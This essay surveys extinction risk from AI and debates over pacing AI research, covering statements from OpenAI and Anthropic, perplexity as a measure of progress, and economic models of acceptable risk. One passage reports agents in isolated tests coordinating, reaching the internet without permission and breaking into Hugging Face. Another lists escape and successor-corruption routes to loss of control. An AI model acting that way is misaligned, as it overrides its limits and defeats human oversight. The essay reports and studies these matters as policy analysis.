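# Extinction risk and the pace of AI research: deciding as a company, a country or a species

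## What deciding the pace of AI research means

The pace of AI research is the speed at which the most advanced AI systems become more capable. In practice, a handful of companies set it. Since at least 2023, people inside and outside those companies have argued over whether someone should limit it, because systems that improve faster than people learn to control them might, in the worst case, kill everyone. Who should limit it is a separate question. A company can decide for itself, a government can decide for the companies under its laws, and an international body could in principle decide for everyone. The same estimate of the danger can lead to a different choice at each of these levels.

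OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has drawn a similar division. In its statement *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman look at AI development through three "overlapping lenses": commercial, national and human. Through the commercial lens, they favour competition because it drives progress, gives people a choice and helps to keep power from concentrating. Through the national lens, they see countries as having a growing stake in developing the most capable systems for their security and, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* summarises the argument, their economic competitiveness. Through the human lens, the case for limits comes first. They would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, than build it in a way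 that makes humanity lose control over its own future, and they propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities.

The first two lenses mostly favour speed, with some reservations. According to People Matters, Altman and Brockman want an industry in which many companies can succeed rather than a race with one winner, and they ask for common standards so that careful developers do not lose out to careless ones. OpenAI can also consider its work through the lens of all humanity, but it still has only a company's power to act on what it concludes. It can hold back its own models, but not those of other developers.

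### Extinction and smaller catastrophes

Extinction risk is the probability that some cause, here advanced AI, kills all humans. Extinction differs from a war or an epidemic that kills most people because it leaves no survivors, who can rebuild and change whatever rule or habit let the disaster happen.

Most of the harms that people in the industry describe are of the smaller kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Humanity would survive such an attack. In a borderline case, people stay alive but no longer decide anything that matters. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating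 AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, place this "marginalization" next to extinction at the extreme end of what could go wrong. The paper's 22 authors come from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

The main routes to such an end are these:

- Loss of control: AI systems with aims their makers did not intend could corrupt the development of their successors, or escape the computers that hold them and form networks that nobody can shut down.
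- Engineered pandemics: AI could speed up the design of viruses and of vaccines alike, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture each vaccine, ship it and inject it.
- War: a state that expects a rival to turn a modest lead in AI into a decisive military advantage has a reason to strike first.

All three dangers come from Chan and colleagues, but the paper explicitly ties extinction to loss of control. Whether a pandemic or a war could kill everybody, rather than a great many people, is a separate question. Someone who doubts that either could may still think both dangers are large enough to justify slowing AI research.

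An estimate of extinction risk means little without a date and a condition. "Ten per cent" might mean by 2030 or by 2100, and it might assume that research goes on as now or that governments step in. The number that matters for a decision about pace is the difference between the risk at one speed and the risk at another. Someone who thinks the risk is high but the same at every speed has no reason, on that ground, to slow down. Any case for slowing down therefore has to assume, in some form, that people's choices affect the risk. Amodei (2026) takes this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that AI is a throw of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and holds that the size of the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them.

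### Pace, pacing and pause

Pacing means limiting the speed of research so that safety work keeps up, without stopping development. As Amodei describes it, training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take adequate time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Pausing means stopping a defined kind of development for a time, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it interrupted training and evaluation for its most capable models. In his second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build AI first and the world would lose or postpone its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

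Limiting the pace of AI research requires a way to measure it, and there is no agreed measure. One candidate is the amount of computation that goes into a model, but this misses part of the progress, because researchers also find ways to get more out of the same computation. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity instead. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Its log-perplexity is the average of −log p over a text on which it has not trained, where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero.

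The scale is compressed, so small differences in value can accompany large differences in ability. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI reports that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value, and he does not know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.7. The measure may therefore show how fast a developer is moving but not which abilities will come next. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a similar reservation from a staff member of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, who said that perplexity may not be exactly the right measure for pacing but is much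 better than computation alone.

METR's own tests are limited in a different way. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Their evidence comes from public models, so it excludes any that companies use only internally.

That gap matters because a company decides about pace at several points, and the public sees little of most of them:

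1. Starting a training run. A run for a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached so far, can take three months or more, and a company that starts later has its next model later.
2. Using the finished model inside the company, where its staff can give it real work before any customer has seen it.
3. Using it to build its successor, by letting it write code, run experiments or propose designs for the next model.
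4. Releasing it to customers.

Public argument tends to focus on the last of these, but a company can delay a release without slowing its research. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra was available by mid-November 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, and Mowshowitz reports that the perplexity curve OpenAI published soon afterwards already included an internal model ahead of GPT-6.2. OpenAI's researchers can keep working with that model however long the company withholds it from the public. In September, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Delaying a release does protect outsiders from misuse of the model in the meantime, and it costs the company revenue that it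 might have spent on research. But it does little to limit the danger that arises inside the company.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

The argument of 2026 began with the third decision on the list, using a model to build its successor. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round. The self-improvement is "full" when no human takes part. If this happens fast enough that years of progress take months or less, researchers call it an intelligence explosion.

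Part of the loop exists already. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, against a few per cent at the start of 2025, and that the share of its research and development which they complete under only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% within half a year. These figures are self-reported, and they don't show whether the loop will speed up or fade. Chan and colleagues condense much of that dispute into one quantity, r, the returns to research effort. Suppose that AI does all of the research. Each advance enlarges the automated workforce, because better and cheaper systems amount to more researchers, but each advance also takes more work to find than the one before. If r is below 1, the added difficulty outweighs the added workforce and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at the same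 speed. If r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

Estimates from historical data put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and there were no other constraints, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation. But other constraints may well slow progress, such as the computation needed for experiments. The limited data available suggest that improvements in software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows yet whether they must. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that automation had not reached the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

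Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has since gone further, moving his baseline for an intelligence explosion to 2027 after METR published work on the acceleration of AI research. Mowshowitz agrees that 2027 is possible, but he thinks many people changed their minds too much, and he tells readers to be ready for things to look mostly normal in 2029.

The companies explain the recent acceleration differently. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI has become better at building the next generation of AI. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI also saw its perplexity curve steepen sharply in 2026, but credits mainly long-term research and investment in computation, and automation only in part. Both claims could be true, since they concern different companies and perhaps different measures. The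 difference still matters for policy, because if investment is the main cause, a limit on automated research would leave most of the present speed unchanged, though it might prevent a later and much sharper acceleration.

Amodei's other reason for urgency was an incident in July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to take cybersecurity tests isolated from one another, coordinated their work, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was physically hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm that disregarded its instructions in the same way could have done catastrophic damage. He also says that similar, milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

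He also explains why he saw no use in a slowdown in 2023, when a well-known open letter asked for one. He didn't see what anybody would do with the extra time, because the models of that year could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Models in 2026 display the faults that safety researchers want to understand, so he thinks an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. The argument depends on how well companies use the time. It also implies that there is a best moment to slow down, late enough to have something to study and early enough to act on what one learns, and nothing guarantees that anyone will recognise that moment.

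### The employees' statement and Amodei's three steps

Many of the people who do AI research had already asked for a way to slow it by the time Amodei wrote. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement, employees of frontier AI companies ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatories at its launch on 28 July (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and 1,386 by September. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Google DeepMind.

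The signatories want the means of slowing down to exist before anyone needs them, but they do not ask for a slowdown now. They appeal to a government and want the effort to be international because, they say, each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Some reports put this more strongly. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* paraphrases it as a claim that no company or country can slow things down alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) states that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". But a company under pressure may still slow down and accept the disadvantage, and researchers can investigate how large that disadvantage would be for a company or a country. The signatures are good evidence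 that people close to the work feel the pressure, but much weaker evidence that nobody could resist it.

Amodei took up the phrase "pacing the frontier" in his September 2026 essay and set out three steps, each needing more parties than the one before. First, a company lets a team of embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. A company can do this alone. Anthropic committed to it immediately, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Third, the United States and other democracies coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, with attention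 to how to verify compliance.

Like OpenAI's lenses, Amodei's steps run from the company outwards to the world, but they distinguish the parties that would have to act, whereas Altman and Brockman distinguish the interests that bear on a decision. OpenAI's middle lens is a country, while Amodei's middle step is a group of companies and governments that share a political system. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he considers keeping the democracies' lead over autocracies as large as possible a key part of pacing, and he thinks a global agreement to pause is unlikely. His second step is therefore a plan both to show restraint and to stay ahead, and these aims can conflict if restraint uses up the lead.

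Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but does not accept that Amodei has the standing to propose the solution. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race its chief executive proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Embedded evaluators partly answer this objection, since they would let outsiders check what a company actually does. But Amodei describes their task as verifying and reporting, so under the first step alone the company still decides how fast it goes.

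## Whose losses a company, a country and humanity count

When a company sets its own speed, other people bear most of the harm if that speed turns out to be too high. Economists call harm to people other than the decision-maker an external cost. A factory that dumps waste into a river saves the price of disposal, while people downstream lose their drinking water. The owners don't have to be wicked or misinformed to do this, because they don't pay for the water. In the same way, a company and a government can agree exactly on how dangerous AI research is and still disagree about slowing it, because they count different losses.

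### The value of one percentage point

The totals can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that a delay in AI research would lower extinction risk by one percentage point, and that everybody agrees it would.

- A company worth $1.5 trillion can lose at most its whole value. One per cent of that is $15 billion, so the delay is worth $15 billion to the company.
- A country of 340 million people, whose government values each life at $10 million, has $3,400 trillion to lose. The delay is worth $34 trillion to it.
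- A world of 8.2 billion people, at the same price per life, has $82,000 trillion to lose. The delay is worth $820 trillion to humanity.

The price of $10 million is close to what American agencies use when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. As Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the agencies get it mainly from wages in risky jobs. If 10,000 workers each give up $1,000 a year for a job with a one-in-10,000 lower annual risk of death, together they give up $10 million to avoid one expected death. Because the price comes from small risks to individuals, nobody knows how well it applies to the loss of everybody at once. It is also an American price, and people in poorer countries can afford to pay less for safety, so the world total is probably too high. That total would still be several times the national one if each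 life elsewhere counted for $2 million.

The step from company to country multiplies the value of the delay by more than 2,000, and the step from country to world multiplies it by 24. If the delay costs a trillion dollars, the company refuses it, while the country and humanity both accept. The country and humanity would disagree only if the delay cost more than $34 trillion, which is more than the American economy produces in a year. So the step from company to country makes most of the difference to the choice, even if the government cares about nobody abroad.

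This result needs testing. A company leaves out benefits as well as harms, because it cannot charge patients everything a cure is worth to them. A government that counts its citizens' lives should also count their losses from the delay, including cures that come too late, and these losses can be very large.

Executives and shareholders would also die in an extinction. If 10,000 of them each valued their own life at $10 million, avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk would be worth another $1 billion to them, which adds little to the company's $15 billion. Each has the same reason for caution as any other citizen, but a much larger reward for speed. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity should. Such actors count the loss of their own lives but not the loss of future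 generations, and a successful AI might extend their lives a great deal.

The weakest assumption in the example is that the delay lowers the risk at all. If one company waits and a competitor reaches the same capability a month later, the delay may lower the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. It is then worth $150 million to the company, $340 billion to the country and $8.2 trillion to the world. If the delay doesn't lower the risk, it is worth nothing, however many people the decision-maker counts. A government can bind all the companies under its laws, which makes a real reduction more likely, but it can't bind companies abroad.

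### The national case for spending

Shulman and Thornley argue that a government needs no unusual moral views to justify large spending against catastrophe. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Their calculation for the United States goes as follows:

1. A package of preventive measures costs less than $400 billion over a decade and lowers the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
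2. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least five ninths of that, about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people this saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is still worth $646 billion today.

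The package passes a cost-benefit test, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Under the assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, which are a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

The figure of 0.1 points is a judgement, however. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit the evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Most of the money goes to defence against pandemics, while research on AI safety and governance gets up to $10 billion. Their argument is for spending, and doesn't directly show that slowing AI research would pass the same test. In fact, they list one way of slowing research, paying scientists large salaries to do something else, among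 the measures a government could take only at extreme cost to people alive today.

The basic calculation leaves out foreigners, which can change the result. A measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would not be worthwhile for the United States alone, but could be for a coalition of countries that shared the cost. Shulman and Thornley leave out future people for a different reason. They accept that extinction would prevent an enormous number of lives, but they think voters would not long support a policy that gave those lives full weight, because it would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk. They expect policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to remove almost as much of the risk, at a cost voters would accept.

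Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how large the bill should be. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. His model has a typical citizen divide income between consumption and safety, and the best division satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

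Here s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the extinction risk, and η is the percentage by which that risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, V is about 180. With a risk of 1% and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so the best share is nearly 1.8%.

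The full model gives higher numbers. In the baseline, there is a single 1% risk of extinction, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with the parameters drawn at random, and the best share of output to spend averaged 8.1%. In a third of the simulations, the best share was zero. This happens when the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it. For example, if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, with everything else at the baseline, the citizen should spend nothing.

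In January 2026, Jones said that he could not give the exact figure but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now", according to Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he teaches. In his paper, he also notes the "huge externalities" of what AI companies do and asks whether a tax on the chips that run AI should pay for safety research. His model assumes that dangerous AI will arrive, so it can be used to work out how much to spend on protection, but not whether to go ahead with building it.

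### How much risk growth is worth

Jones (2023) takes up that other choice in *The A.I. Dilemma*. A single planner runs a powerful AI for T years. Each year raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone, so that after T years consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT) and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). The planner should continue until

v(c) = g / δ,

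where c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth some $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000. As people get richer they have more to lose and need extra money less, so v rises, and at some point another year of growth is no longer worth the danger.

The size of the population drops out of this equation. A larger population has more lives at risk, but it also has more people who enjoy the growth. A country and humanity therefore reach the same answer if everyone shares the gains and the danger equally. Their answers differ when one country pays for a delay that protects everyone, or when one country would keep most of the gains. A company differs from both because it weighs its profits against a loss that cannot exceed its own value.

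How long the planner continues depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries an extinction risk of 1% a year. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, satisfaction has an upper limit, and the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. At an extinction risk of 2% a year, the planner never starts, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and the model is meant to show how sensitive the answer is.

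He then considers a one-time gamble for humanity. AI either kills everyone immediately or raises growth from 2% to 10% and, in some versions, halves mortality, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner should accept, including in an extreme case where AI makes consumption infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
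|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a few percentage points of extinction risk, whereas longer lives justify a risk of 25% or more. Extinction takes away years of life and medicine adds them, so trading one for the other avoids the diminishing returns that money brings. Someone who expects AI mainly to make people rich should therefore be more cautious than someone who expects it to cure ageing. Poor people also gain more from growth and would accept more risk for it, so a poor country's government could reasonably choose a faster pace than a rich country's, even if both estimate the danger to be the same.

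### What waiting can buy

The planner in the table has to take the gamble now or never. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in a post that extends *The A.I. Dilemma*, adds the option to pause for safety work and also includes economic growth from sources other than AI. That growth weakens the case for accepting high risk, since people who turn down the gamble still get richer.

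Waiting is also valuable because it gives people time to learn. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show, in Jones's summary, that delaying a technology with large benefits and large costs can be best if the costs are hard to reverse. A society can start slowly and speed up if the technology proves harmless, but it cannot undo a catastrophe caused by adopting it fast. In the extreme case of extinction, nobody would survive to use what was learned.

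Delay can also add risk. In work on economic growth and existential risk, Aschenbrenner and Trammell suggest that humanity may live in a "time of perils", advanced enough to be in great danger but not yet rich enough to spend properly on protection. Faster growth can then lower the total risk by shortening the dangerous period. Whether delay reduces risk depends on whether the danger comes from the passage of time or from progress itself. Suppose that each year at the present level of technology carries a 0.2% risk from dangers such as engineered pandemics, and that the step to the next level carries a 1% risk however fast people take it. Taking ten years over the step instead of five then adds about one percentage point of risk without making the step safer. Slowing down helps only if people use the extra years to make the step less dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation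 of Frontier Compute*, points out that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as moving along a single line, with only its speed varying. A planner can also change its direction by moving computation from capability research to safety research.

Gan has modelled that shift in two papers, using numbers from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One is a 75% chance of irreversible loss of control if a leading laboratory goes at full speed through an 18-month takeoff, in which AI progresses from automating programming to surpassing top experts. The group offered this number as a worked example, and Gan uses it as a scenario, not an estimate.

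Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both a cap on the monthly danger and a delay of at most 12 months. In the scenario, safety research must halve the danger about 5.8 times before the final model meets the cap. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the laboratory puts all its computation into safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 months, and the regulator has 30 months in total. Both promises can therefore hold only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. The actual requirement is higher, because the laboratory also needs computation to build the models.

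Gan's proposed solution relies on the growth of computing power. The laboratory first does only safety research, then follows the same development path it would have followed at full speed. In the scenario its computation quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that starts a year late needs an eighth of its computation for capability research instead of half, and can put much of the rest into safety. This policy reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even when safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. Customers lose all the value of the services they would otherwise have had over the first two years, and 13% of it over five years.

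In the other paper, Gan asks whether a laboratory should take the extra computation for safety from customers or from capability research, and measures both options by the services customers lose. If customers give up 11.5% of their services during the takeoff and safety work comes early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it started at 25%, without delaying any capability. Whether taking computation from customers leaves them with the smaller loss depends on how much they can use once the research is done. If they can take over nearly all of it, they lose a great deal with every month of delay. But Gan also notes that in one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of spending on computation was for purposes other than serving paying customers. When research has such a large share, cutting it causes less delay and becomes the option with the smaller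 loss for customers.

Both papers model one laboratory and a regulator who can control it, and they include a rival only as a deadline. Their conclusions also depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If it provides very little, a delay deprives people of services and saves hardly anyone.

### The people who die in the meantime

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts these deaths among the losses from delaying superintelligence, which might cure the diseases and ageing behind most of them. He compares developing AI to a dangerous heart operation and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The heart patient may die during surgery, but will die later without it.

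At 170,000 deaths a day, some 62 million people die in a year, or about 0.76% of the world's population. If AI would eventually have saved all of them, and if a year's delay in research means a year's delay in cures, then a one-year delay has to lower extinction risk by more than 0.76 percentage points to save more living people than die because of it. The delay in the earlier example, which lowers the risk by one point, would narrowly meet that condition if it lasted a year, but not if it lasted eighteen months. If AI would have saved only a tenth of those people, the delay needs to lower the risk by only a tenth as much. The delay would also cause fewer deaths if clinical trials hold up new medicines more than a shortage of ideas does.

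Bostrom compares life expectancies. Without superintelligence, an average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give about 1,400 years. Launching immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

and that holds for any x below about 97%. The result rests almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If AI raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, the same formula would give a limit of 33%. And a higher average is a weak reason to act. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once, as Bostrom himself observes, and his later models allow for this reluctance.

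Those models also consider delaying a launch. Each month of delay gives safety research time to lower the risk, but people go on dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when the fall in risk from waiting longer no longer makes up for those deaths. In most cases, the best delay is a few years at most. It is longest when safety research makes slow but steady progress, because very fast progress soon leaves little risk to remove, and very slow progress lowers the risk too little to justify waiting.

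Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after the first fully capable system exists, because researchers can then test that system instead of its predecessors. So he often recommends building it quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's argument about timing also depends on having the right systems to study. Bostrom warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

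The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait, so Bostrom expects them to prefer an earlier launch than healthy and comfortable people would. A single figure for the best delay hides this conflict. Anyone deciding for everyone also needs some claim to their consent. In the forum discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic objects that the calculation assumes away almost all moral and practical problems, and expects people to cite it as a general argument for going faster. A respondent in the same discussion concedes that the interests of existing people are only one part of a plausible moral view, but defends studying them separately.

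### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's earlier "Astronomical Waste" (2003) instead took the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live in the future. It showed that even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. If humanity could last a billion years, for example, one more percentage point of survival probability would be worth an expected ten million years of human history, far more than the decade or century lost to a delay. The 62 million deaths a year are just as bad on this view, but the possible loss of all future lives outweighs them.

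The two works answer different questions, so they do not contradict each other. If the cures come 50 years late, a person alive now may die before they arrive, but humanity can still have its future. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom emphasises that he had left the impersonal view for later work, and that an overall judgement would have to include factors he had not covered.

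In *How Much Should We Spend*, counting even one future generation as large as the present one raises the best spending in Jones's baseline from 15.8% to 29.5% of output. But in *The A.I. Dilemma*, putting more weight on the future can make the planner accept more risk. With very little discounting, infinite consumption and γ equal to 2, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% if there is no medical progress, but rises above 90% if AI also halves mortality, because Jones then counts longer lives for every later generation as well.

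That second result arises because the choice is between launching AI now and never launching it. A planner who could launch it 30 years later at a lower risk would still give nearly all those generations their longer lives, and would have no reason to take a 90% chance of extinction to get them sooner. Concern for future people therefore favours waiting when a delay lowers the risk and the technology still arrives, but not when other dangers, such as pandemics or nuclear war, build up faster than AI becomes safe.

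In practice, none of the three kinds of decision-maker fully counts future people. A company discounts future profits heavily, and a government answers to living voters. An international body would answer to governments, so deciding at the level of humanity would take account of people in other countries but not necessarily future generations.

### How likely extinction is, and whether the number can guide policy

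Published estimates of the danger from AI range from about one per cent to near certainty, and they measure different things:

- Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. According to Jones, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the means were above 10%.
- Toby Ord, a philosopher, gave 10% over a century in 2020. He multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrived.
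- Joseph Carlsmith put the risk from AI systems that can plan and strategise at more than 10% before 2070, as Shulman and Thornley report.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present knowledge.

Jones uses 1% as a deliberately cautious baseline. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe also includes a permanent collapse that leaves people alive, so most of these figures are somewhat higher than the same person's figure for extinction would be. The surveys also predate the systems of 2026. Shulman and Thornley mention evidence that machine learning researchers give implausibly different answers when the wording changes slightly, which is a reason not to read much into the gap between 5% and 10%.

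That gap makes little difference to some choices. In Jones's table, with γ at 2 and growth of 10%, a planner at either figure should refuse the gamble if AI does nothing for health and accept it if AI doubles life expectancy. A disagreement between 0.1% and 1% matters more, because Jones's citizen spends nothing at 0.1% and 15.8% of output at 1%.

Some critics think the danger is too distant to deserve priority. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) advised policymakers to devote most of their effort to more urgent harms. It argued that progress had slowed, that larger training runs were yielding diminishing returns, and that there was "not a shred of evidence" of AI agents coming close to the research ability of an ordinary human technician. Anthropic's figures on automated research and the assessment by Chan and colleagues suggest that much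 of this is now out of date. The commentary also called it extremely risky to develop generally intelligent systems before researchers make progress on controlling them. Its case for waiting assumed there was plenty of time, so if time is short, its reasoning supports acting sooner.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's argument in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) depends less on forecasts. They think people who misuse AI will cause serious harm long before any system acts on its own, and they fear that rules against a future rogue AI would strengthen the companies that ask for them. If industry leaders really believed that the next systems might kill everyone, they argue, those leaders should shut down their data centres. One can accept part of this and still favour pacing. Someone who puts the risk at 1% does not expect the next model to kill everyone, but the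 sums above suggest that a country should give up a good deal to lower that risk. Outside checks on companies can also protect people from present misuse. But a general slowdown leaves patients and customers somewhat worse off, whether or not it protects anyone from the harms that Lazar and colleagues put first.

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, raise a different objection, that probabilities of extinction are too speculative to set policy. No global catastrophe of the kind that Shulman and Thornley define has ever happened, so nobody can calculate the risk from past frequencies, as one can for car accidents. Forecasters who say 2% and 20% can't settle their disagreement by comparing their forecasts with outcomes, because extinction can happen at most once and nobody would be left to make the comparison.

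Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates need not be accurate, because it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value. A government can therefore calculate how much a delay would have to lower the risk to be worth its cost, and then judge whether a reduction of that size is believable. If a delay costs the United States $340 billion and each life is valued at $10 million, the delay would have to lower the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. A government that refuses to use any number still has to choose a pace, and if it lets research run at full speed, it acts as if a delay would lower the risk by less than this.

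The critics can answer that the same method would justify spending on almost any danger, as long as the imagined losses are large enough. To answer this objection, supporters of a delay would have to show that it would lower the risk by allowing safety work that people would not otherwise do in time, and there is even less evidence for that than for the risk itself.

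## When any one developer can go ahead alone

Even developers who gave full weight to every life in the world could disagree about whether a step in AI research is too dangerous, because their estimates of the danger would vary. If each of them is free to take the step, the most optimistic one decides for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. The more developers there are who can act alone, the more likely it is that one of them takes a harmful step, even if they all mean well and none is biased.

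One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have brought some in. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, decided that a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Because one person could introduce them alone, it made no difference how many others had decided against it.

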